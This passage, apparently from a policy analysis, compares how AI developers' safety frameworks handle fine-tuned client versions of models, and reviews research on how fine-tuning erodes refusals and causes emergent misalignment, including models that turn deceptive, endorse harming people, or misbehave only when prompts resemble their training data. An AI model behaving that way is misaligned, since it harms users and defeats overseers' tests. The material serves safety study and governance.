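The author also found it unclear whether Anthropic had missed the separate deadline for internal models. The 30 days to publish start only when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for deciding this. If Anthropic had made that determination on the first day, it would have had to publish by 25 March. It later rated the risk of misalignment as very low "but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the difference was significant.

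Anthropic has since revised the clauses, though it hasn't presented the revisions as a response to the post. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, before the announcement. Version 3.3, in May, refined the rules for off-cycle updates. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analyzed in public, including in system cards, and not only with those in the latest Risk Report, as it did before. This makes an update less likely for a client version of an older model, because the comparison usually includes a newer, more capable flagship.

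Another revision removed biology from the rule on internal models. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined the relevant risks of these models in a footnote that pointed to all of its capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The forum post criticized the footnote as confusing. In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced it with a clearer statement in the main text that names only misalignment and automated research. The changelog doesn't specifically mention this narrowing, which is the kind of unannounced change that Zhu found across the industry.

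The two gaps that matter most for client versions remain. Anthropic still hasn't defined public deployment in the scope section or set a deadline for deciding that a model is risky enough to report.

### Contract review and other ways to reach a client version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, must review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. An agreement to supply a security agency with a customized model would presumably be major. The officer could object to a contract that forbade monitoring, for example, or required Anthropic to switch off protections it has promised to maintain.

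However, if the policy doesn't require a new assessment of a client version, a contract can pass review without one. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so they could decide that a client version is publicly deployed. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish that decision or the result of a contract review. As with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, outsiders would not learn that anyone had considered the question.

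The policy's promises about safeguards may be more useful. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, a set of filters, access controls and security measures named after its AI Safety Levels. It doesn't limit this commitment to public models. But the protections allow exemptions from the filters for trusted users. In 2024 notes on its plans for such exemptions, Anthropic said it would vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and that this vetting would compensate for weaker safeguards. A client version could therefore run with fewer filters and still comply, much as OpenAI's framework permits trust-based access.

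Anthropic must also keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or report noteworthy deviations later. If a report stated that filters covered all outside use and Anthropic then exempted a large client, it would have to disclose the exemption even if the client's model was out of scope. A report that described filters on public products and mentioned exceptions for vetted users could avoid this, because few exemptions would deviate from it.

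Anthropic can also include a client version, because it reserves the right to add models to a Risk Report voluntarily. Doing so "does not expand the commitments below", so covering a model once does not oblige Anthropic to cover it again. There is some precedent for including one, since Anthropic listed Claude Gov among the model variants in its February 2026 report.

Anthropic expects to assess similar models together where separate analyses would be redundant, and it must justify each grouping. This could be a sensible way to handle client versions. For a model trained on a bank's fraud files, a sentence explaining why the training could not have made it more capable in biology might be enough. For a reduced-refusal model, Anthropic would have to explain why results that depended on refusals still applied. But the duty to justify a grouping applies only to models already in scope, so Anthropic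 would not have to explain why it had left a client version out.

### What Anthropic may redact

Even if a Risk Report covers a client version, the public may not be able to read about it. Anthropic may redact material to comply with national security restrictions or "contractual obligations with third parties", or to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy. A contract with an intelligence agency could involve most of these grounds. The contractual ground is unusual because Anthropic helps to create it when it agrees to keep a client's model confidential.

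Since version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. If a passage were redacted with the explanation "contractual obligations", readers would at least know that something was missing, but they would see no sign of a client version that was never in scope.

Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who may raise concerns. Before version 3.4 of the policy, it had promised to share it with all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging its conclusions. A client version with dangerous biological abilities wouldn't meet the first condition. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz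 noted that it had not done so for the August report. Williams and Freund saw the reliance on self-reporting as a weakness of the whole approach, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Reviewers who get access depend on what Anthropic has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review or redacted it but did neither, and they expected the terms of future reviews to be different. In a full review under the policy, Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so a reviewer might well see a passage that a client's contract kept from the public. But if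 Anthropic had decided that the client's model was out of scope, the report might not discuss it at all.

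## How other developers' policies treat fine-tuned models

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would all reassess a fine-tuned model if the training had changed it enough. They measure that change in different ways, and most client versions probably wouldn't have changed enough to be reassessed. Google DeepMind and Meta also require less for a model provided privately to a few organizations. None of the four has a rule on who must test a model after a client has trained it.

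Three of these companies updated their policies in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was updated to version 3.1 on 17 April, the latest version listed on the company's *Frontier safety* page. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same name as an OpenAI document, dates from February. Amazon appears to still use its Frontier Model Safety Framework from February 2025.

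### How much a model has to change

Google DeepMind runs a full set of threat tests, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. It treats two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". A version fine-tuned for a client would therefore normally count as a later version of an existing model. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google DeepMind also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

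To find out, the company runs a less extensive check when a round of post-training ends. The check covers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. The company may also run light versions of the threat tests. This works reasonably well for a general model under development, because a model whose general scores rise often gets better at dangerous tasks too. It works less well for client versions, because training on one laboratory's records could make a model much better at chemistry without raising its general scores, and the light threat tests that might reveal this are optional.

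A model fine-tuned to refuse less would not need another capability assessment either if it has gained no new capabilities, but its weaker refusals would matter later. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind won't release it externally until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk, and that review can consider how often the model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks. Since "model" can mean a single version, the review should also cover a client version with weaker refusals.

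Under Meta's framework, a fine-tuned model keeps the base model's risk rating if its capabilities in the framework's risk areas have increased by only a "non-material" amount. It remains subject to "at least equivalent mitigations". Meta doesn't define "non-material", but the rule accepts that fine-tuning can make a model somewhat more dangerous without changing its rating. Meta plans to publish a new report when an update uses substantially more computing power, takes the model over a risk threshold or materially increases its capabilities in a risk area. Someone therefore has to measure or estimate the increase in capabilities before Meta can know which rule applies.

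The demand for equivalent mitigations is the four policies' clearest rule on what happens to the base model's safeguards. Meta gives an example of a measurable standard, under which a model above the moderate risk level should respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals on biological weapons, and to at least 40% under typical adversarial attacks. An outsider with access to a client version could check whether it still met that standard. But Meta also sees benefits in giving trusted researchers access with "reduced mitigations", and it doesn't explain whether vetting a client counts as equivalent to the refusals that vetting replaces.

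Microsoft is the only one of the four to set a numerical threshold for fine-tuning. It screens models that come under frontier AI laws in the European Union, California or New York. It also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computation used to train the base model. If it doesn't know that figure for another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

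Almost no model customized for a client would reach this level. The computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the base model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, one pass through a client's 10-billion-token archive would take about a thousandth as much computing power. The client would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach this level.

Microsoft's other trigger is more useful for client versions. After a model's first in-depth assessment, Microsoft repeats the assessment if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially. Its examples include "significant fine-tuning that might affect tracked high-risk capabilities". It sets no minimum amount of computing power for this, so a small but dangerous round of training could qualify if Microsoft recognized the danger.

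Amazon evaluates new frontier models before deployment and re-evaluates deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" means Amazon has to test even without evidence of a gain. But "major updates" suggests changes to the model that all customers use. Customizing a version for one client leaves that shared model unchanged, so Amazon could regard the version as a separate product rather than an update.

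### Private releases to a single client

Anthropic's policy leaves it unclear whether a model supplied to one organization is public or internal. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by defining external deployment as release to anyone outside Google, but it makes an exception that most client versions could fit. The company may skip the critical capability assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, which it defines as a small, private release to particular groups or organizations. The label depends on who receives the model, regardless of what the model can do. Google DeepMind's example is a small number of trusted testers, but the definition also covers the very different case of a security agency that uses its own version every day for years.

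The exception applies only if the responsible internal body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. For the higher set of thresholds, which concern severe harm, that decision also requires a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Assuming that a model has reached a threshold and assessing whether its release would still be safe can be a better use of time than testing it again, particularly if a vetted client uses the model through Google's servers.

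Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on a private decision by a body the company doesn't name. The company commits to sharing information with governments only when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the April update as an improvement overall, but the new governance section as thin and external accountability as limited.

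Meta has a similar category, "limited deployment", for a final version that it releases to a few vetted and trustworthy outside parties. It promises to publish preparedness reports, which describe a model's testing and safeguards, for "closed" and "open" releases. In a closed release, Meta makes the model widely available in its own products, and in an open release, it publishes the weights. A version for one client is neither, so Meta does not appear to have promised a report on it, even if the fine-tuning was substantial.

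Meta's announcement of the policy, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes a broader scope, applying the standards to open models, closed models and controlled access through an API, the connection by which a client's software uses a model. That would probably bring many client versions under the testing rules, but the announcement doesn't promise a public report on them. When Meta reports on a wide release, it plans to include evidence from earlier deployments, even those with fewer safeguards. This would help with a model that a client received early, but most client versions come after the base model's release, when Meta has already published the report.

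Microsoft makes no exception for private releases. Amazon promises in its overview not to deploy a model above a threshold "publicly" without safeguards, but in the section on evaluation it promises not to deploy such a model at all. The second promise would cover a release to a private client.

### When the client does the training

A developer that lets clients train its models can't test every version in advance, but it can test how capable further training could make the base model. Meta has the most developed plan for this. If Meta might offer fine-tuning for a model or release its weights, it first trains the model in the relevant risk areas to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It also tests its safeguards against attackers who can train the model further.

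This approach covers many client versions at once, before any of them exist. But a client may have better data than Meta's testers. A chemical manufacturer with decades of unpublished records, for example, might make the model more capable than Meta estimated. Training methods also improve, so an estimate made at release may be too low a year later.

Microsoft treats the ability to fine-tune a model as a reason to repeat its in-depth assessment. As in OpenAI's example about enabling fine-tuning, Microsoft would then assess the base model, not each version that clients make from it. The one-third rule applies when "Microsoft substantially fine-tunes" a model. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the client is doing the fine-tuning when the client chooses the data and starts a job on Microsoft's servers. This could matter for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which clients can now fine-tune only through Microsoft,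 and for Microsoft AI's own customization service, *Microsoft Frontier Tuning*.

Amazon lists as a safeguard that it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning that could undo their safety training. If this works, it protects every customized version. But Amazon gives no test or passing score for it, and models that refuse less are generally easy to make. The safeguard is also aimed at malicious customers, and Amazon doesn't discuss an honest customer whose data weakens refusals by accident or teaches the model something dangerous. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cautions in its service card for the Nova 2 Lite model that some of the card's content doesn't apply to customized versions.

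Google DeepMind has no rule for training by customers. The closest thing is a safety margin of "alert thresholds" set slightly below its critical thresholds, in case a model reaches a critical threshold before the next assessment. When testing a model, Google DeepMind also tries to account for the systems that others are likely to build with it. Both measures leave some room for gains from customer training, but Google DeepMind bases the size of the margin on how fast it expects AI to progress, and training on a client's data could produce a sudden gain in one field.

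### One client version under four policies

| Developer and version | Which models it assesses | What leads to another assessment | Rule on fine-tuned versions | If the client does the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | New frontier models, before first release outside Google | A capability gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Normally later versions of the same model | No rule |
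| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | New or substantially modified models with high capability in a risk area or at least 10²⁶ operations of training | For a new public report: much more computing power, a crossed threshold or a material gain in a risk area | Keep the base model's rating and equivalent safeguards if the change is non-material | Meta tests the base model with extra training first |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Models under frontier AI laws, and models it fine-tunes with over a third of the base model's computing power | Six months since the last screening, or a material change in risk | Significant fine-tuning can lead to an in-depth assessment | Microsoft reassesses the base model when it enables fine-tuning |
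| Amazon, February 2025 | New frontier models, before deployment | A major update that could meaningfully enhance capabilities | No separate rule | Amazon trains models to resist malicious fine-tuning, with no rule on who tests the result |

Suppose a chemical manufacturer wants a model to help its engineers prevent accidents. An AI developer takes its second-best model, which scored just below its chemical weapons threshold, and trains it on 10 billion tokens of the manufacturer's records. The new version plans hazardous reactions better than any of the developer's other models and refuses fewer questions about toxic compounds. Its scores on general benchmarks haven't changed, and only the manufacturer's engineers can use it.

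Testing at fixed intervals would eventually cover this version even if nobody suspected a problem, but the engineers might use it for months first. Microsoft reduces the delay by also screening models before deployment. However, the one-third rule wouldn't cover the manufacturer's version, and the screening relies on general benchmarks, on which the version's scores haven't changed. Microsoft would be more likely to catch it as a material change in risk, because it would already have done an in-depth assessment of a base model so close to the threshold.

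A policy that responds to a jump in capability, like Google DeepMind's, puts the check at the right moment, as soon as the training ends. But the general scores would again show no jump, so the result would depend on whether someone chose to run the chemistry tests. Google DeepMind could also skip the full assessment because the release is private. It would then have to decide whether it was safe to give these engineers a model that had crossed the threshold.

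Amazon tests before each major release or update, so whether it would test a customized model depends on what it counts as major. A model fine-tuned for one manufacturer is a minor product, but its capabilities may differ substantially from the original model's. If Amazon counted that as major, the model would get a full evaluation before anyone used it, which would be the best result under any of these policies.

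A policy that covered only a developer's most capable model would miss this version, since its base model was second-best. Meta avoids this gap by considering each risk area separately. It counts a new or substantially modified model as frontier AI if the model is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any one area, and the manufacturer's version is more capable in chemistry. But if Meta regarded the fine-tuning as non-material, the version would keep the base model's rating, which is below a threshold the version may now have crossed.

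### Policies without a timetable, and what scores can show

In its December 2025 comparison, METR found concrete timing for evaluations in nine of the twelve policies, all except those of xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere. Without a timetable, a reader can't tell when a company will test a new flagship model, let alone a version it later trains for a client.

The three policies differ in other ways that could affect client versions. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which could make it easy to compare results for a base model and its client version. NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on a model's intended use and autonomy, so a new use could in principle change the category even if the model's abilities stayed the same. Cohere gives more attention to harms such as malware and illegal discrimination than to catastrophes. METR found capability thresholds in xAI's policy but not in the other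 two. METR's account of xAI may be out of date, because the Future of Life Institute listed xAI in July 2026 among companies with new or updated frameworks. Mistral AI had no framework in METR's index in December 2025, so it had no scope clause to compare.

METR recorded whether a policy gives a timetable, but that timetable may not cover modified models. Amazon, for example, is among the nine with a timetable, although it has no rule on who tests a model that a customer has trained.

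Stelling and colleagues examined the same twelve companies in more detail. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them by whether they concern identifying, analyzing, treating or governing risk. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the policy, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that combined its peers' best commitments would have scored 75%.

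A total score can't show whether a policy covers client versions, because a company could score well for board oversight and threat analysis while leaving those versions out. Even a relevant commitment can be hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues think developers should verify that safeguards work throughout a model's life, including when its capabilities stay the same. That principle fits a reduced-refusal model well, but a company could adopt it and still not regard a client's version as part of the original model's life.

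A policy's silence on client versions is also weak evidence of actual practice, since the company might test every one anyway. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not match what companies do, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves judgment. The scores also predate some of the most relevant rules. Microsoft defined substantial fine-tuning in February 2026, and Google DeepMind added a glossary defining low-risk releases that April.

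Stelling and colleagues found that most developers keep discretion over significant actions by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Meta wrote its list of occasions for a new preparedness report after the study, and that list applies "as appropriate", so even a client version that seems to fit it might not get a report.

### The case for general wording

Developers have good reasons not to write a detailed rule for every fine-tuned model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the frameworks as adding scrutiny, beyond a company's ordinary risk management, for the most severe risks from the most advanced models. Sorting risks by severity lets a company spend its effort in proportion to each risk's likelihood and impact. Microsoft says it builds many models for speed and efficiency and wants to reserve in-depth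 assessment for the models that warrant it.

A precise rule can also set the wrong threshold. The Frontier Model Forum points out that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, because AI lacks nuclear engineering's long record of failures, and that developers need to be able to revise their frameworks as they learn. In Microsoft's policy, the exact figure of one third misses nearly every client version, while the vaguer phrase about material changes in risk could cover the dangerous ones.

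Another argument against testing client versions rests on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A client version of an old model may be less dangerous than a newer model that anyone can use, so testing it would tell the developer little. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that if every company compares its models with what others have released, the level of risk they all accept can gradually rise, a problem it calls "risk creep". Google DeepMind allows such comparisons when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

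Proportionality is a strong argument for testing most client versions lightly, but a weaker one for leaving open whether anyone has to look at them. In the chemical manufacturer's case, a short review of the training data would have shown that chemistry was the area to test, and a few automated chemistry tests would cost far less than a full assessment. A developer could promise a similar data review and a few targeted tests for every version it trains itself, and still use general wording for everything else.

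## Whether tests of the base model hold for the client version

If a base model scored well below a capability threshold in a thorough test, a lightly fine-tuned client version will usually be below it too. But the developer can't assume that the client version still refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves like the base model, because even ordinary training can change both. Once the base model is over the threshold, its safeguards matter more than its score, and fine-tuning can weaken some of them.

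### The case for not testing again

A careful developer tests a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, using strong prompts and good tools. OpenAI, for example, uses its highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If the model still stays below the threshold, a version trained on a few thousand of a client's documents should too. OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models is consistent with this reasoning.

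Retesting is also expensive, and a developer whose clients train their own versions may have thousands to test. Most would score about the same as the base model, so testers would learn more by studying the next flagship model.

Developers already apply some test results from one version of a model to another. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) generally treated the model's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. It tested Pro separately only where the extra computing power could materially affect the risk. But a client version, unlike Pro, has different weights from the base model.

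Tests of the base model hold for a client version only if they found nearly all of the base model's dangerous ability, the new training adds little more, and the model's behaviour stays the same. The evidence for the last condition is the weakest.

### How much the first test can miss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is the most direct evidence on how much a model can change with extra training. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if others fine-tuned it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

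They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which produced a version that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another for hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They compared these two versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas.

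The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average on a further set of tests from SecureBio. The hacking version's slight improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. All the models failed completely in simulated networks unless they had hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even with robust fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

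Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released model would have badly underestimated its ability in biology, but could have found most of that ability, without any biology training, by testing a version with fewer refusals and a browsing tool. This supports relying on the first test if it is thorough.

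But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they may not have reached the limit of the model's abilities. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. They also thought further training on large amounts of biology text might add knowledge that their method could not.

METR reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of these. The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text.

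METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. This makes the case for not retesting hard for outsiders to check, because they cannot tell how far a score is below the threshold.

METR also noted that the study did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. A large client could have similar resources.

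Even for the unmodified model, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's capabilities, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. For a client version, the developer should allow for those improvements as well as the effect of the new training.

### How much skill specialist training adds

GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life sciences model that OpenAI supplies to approved organizations, offers a rare direct comparison. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further on biology data, then published scores for both models and for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes these results:

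| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

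Biology training raised GPT-5.5's score on TroubleshootingBench by nine points but made little difference to its scores on most other tests. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing power per answer, yet it scored lower than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench. Testing the base model with far more computing power would therefore have underestimated how much biology training could improve it. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test has only 156 questions and OpenAI gives no margin of error.

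OpenAI repeated only some of its tests of GPT-5.5, the base model, on GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It repeated the biology tests and found the new model's cyber abilities to be at or below the base model's. It carried over the base model's result for AI self-improvement because the new training data was unrelated to that subject. This seems sensible because the one large gain was in practical laboratory work, which is close to what OpenAI trained the model to do.

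In cybersecurity, further training can produce a more permissive model, a more capable one or both. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a version trained mainly to refuse less, not to be significantly more capable. In June, OpenAI updated it to be better at finding and fixing flaws. Digital Today reported that the new version reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could reasonably have relied on GPT-5.5's capability results for the May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, but those results would have been out of date for the June version, even though it had the same name.

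Specialist training can also make a model worse at related work. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the next model in the line, did worse than its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports on them. OpenAI attributed this to shorter, less detailed write-ups. If a model improves at the most dangerous skill but gets worse at others, an average across all cyber tests could hide the improvement.

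Research on smaller open models also finds gains on tasks close to the subject of the training. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a security model's scores on two tests of threat analysis by 5.8 and 9.7 points, but lowered its score on a test of security knowledge by 2.4. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), training on hacking tasks substantially improved models' scores, whereas a model trained for general software engineering did worse than its base model. The size of the base model still strongly predicted success.

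These results support the assumption that training adds little dangerous skill when its subject is unrelated to a threat, but they don't support it when the subject is close to one.

### What ordinary training does to refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more likely to help with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a provider that fine-tunes a model on a customer's harmless data. They made 138 versions of eight open models, most with 1,600 training examples, and asked every version 288 harmful questions. In 84 versions, the share of harmful questions that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

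Training on general instructions and answers weakened refusals in most cases, while training on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly didn't. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, but versions trained on general instructions or coding examples complied with between 34% and 84%. A client that wants an all-purpose office assistant might therefore weaken refusals more than one that wants a model only for calculations, even though its training data looks no more dangerous.

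Chance also affected compliance. When Cao and colleagues repeated most of the training runs with only the random starting point changed, compliance differed between runs by a median of five points and by as much as 26. A developer that has tested one client version therefore can't safely assume that another made with the same recipe would behave the same way.

It is also hard to predict which fine-tuning data is safe. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals remained intact after fine-tuning on a collection of maths problems, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning the same model on the same collection. Different training settings may explain the disagreement, but a developer looking only at the data would not have known which result to expect.

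The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple detectors on the original models' internal activity and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Detectors that read the activity at the end of the user's request still worked almost perfectly. Those that read it just before the answer began missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Whether a classifier that reads internal activity still works after fine-tuning may therefore depend on where in the text it reads that activity. However, these detectors were research tools, and the models were much smaller than today's flagships.

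### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and spoke in favour of harming people, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. This would be a problem in a client version even if the model had gained no dangerous skill, and only an alignment assessment would be likely to find it.

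The effect is real but far from universal. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large, with more than 200 billion parameters (weights).

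*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship between model size and the effect among eight open models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the finding about very large models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets meant to cause the effect and scored the change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers changed very little, which is reassuring for most business clients.

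The risk is higher for a client whose data contains bad behaviour, such as a security agency with an archive of malware or deceptive messages. A legitimate purpose for the data reduces this risk but may not remove it. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching passed the original tests, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that GPT-4.1 trained in this way misbehaved when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

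Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. When 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but the figure rose to 25% when they told it to format its answers as code. With only 20% insecure code, the figure under those instructions was still 22.3%. A client version could therefore pass the base model's alignment tests and still misbehave in the client's daily work, because that work most resembles the data used to customize the model.

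A single overall score can also miss the change. Domingues and colleagues found that, after training on insecure code, the eight models had an average score of zero on the eight original questions, although discriminatory answers had increased. Deception rose more consistently than any other behaviour. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats rose least, so emergent misalignment may matter more for a framework's rules on sabotage and deception than for its rules on weapons.

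Developers may be able to prevent much of this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links the effect to patterns of internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Suppressing these patterns during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided the effect in five of seven cases by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. But early stopping was much less effective for reckless medical advice, where the task was close to the harmful behaviour. A developer also needs to test the model during training to know when to stop.

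### A worked example of the margin

Suppose a developer has a biology test with 600 questions and treats 60% as its capability threshold. The reduced-refusal version of its base model, with good tools, scores 48%, which is 12 points below the threshold. With 600 questions, that score could be off by about four points in either direction, and the developer allows another three points for ability that better prompts or tools might bring out later. This leaves about five points for any gain from the client's training.

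It can then skip another biology test if:

base score + test error + allowance for missed ability + largest plausible gain < threshold

In this case, the margin is wide enough only if the training adds less than five points, because 48 + 4 + 3 plus that gain must be less than 60.

| Client's training data | Largest plausible gain | Expected score with that gain | High estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
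| Office paperwork | 1 point | 49% | 56% | No new biology test |
| General laboratory records | 4 points | 52% | 59% | No new test, but only just |
| Specialist troubleshooting records | 9 points | 57% | 64% | Test again |
| A large archive of pathogen research | 14 points | 62% | 69% | Test again, and prepare safeguards |

A gain of nine points is about what OpenAI measured for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench. In the example, the client version would probably still be below the threshold, but the developer would need a test to be confident of that. If the base model had scored 30%, the margin would have covered every row. If it had scored 54%, the developer could not have ruled out that the base model itself was over the threshold, because 54 + 4 + 3 is 61.

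The gain in capability is the hardest number to estimate, because the developer has to guess it before testing the client version. Results from earlier versions help, but their average can hide rare, large gains. If one client version in 500 gains far more than expected, a developer with 2,000 versions would have about four that are unexpectedly capable. A random sample of 50 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. The developer would do better to use training data to choose which versions to test.

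### When the base model is already over the threshold

Now suppose the base model scores 70%. Its client version might score 68% or 75%, but either score is over the threshold, so it needs strong safeguards. The developer can no longer cite a margin below the threshold as a reason to skip testing.

A new capability test is then useful mainly for checking whether the client version has reached a higher threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models High in both biology and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI still tested GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking abilities before launch and concluded that the model was below Critical. A cyber version of GPT-6 Astra would have no higher threshold to reach, because OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

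The safeguards on a client's version need testing whatever the model scores on a biology test. Suppose the base model scores 70% on that test and refuses 98% of harmful requests, and a separate filter catches 95% of the harmful answers it does give. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 20, and one answer gets past the filter. If fine-tuning leaves the score at 70% but lowers the refusal rate to 60%, the model answers 400 and 20 get past the filter. If the client's version also runs without the filter, all 400 reach users.

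This calculation assumes that the filter works equally well on the additional answers, which the developer would have to check. The drop in refusals is plausible, since some of the Llama versions that Cao and colleagues trained changed by more.

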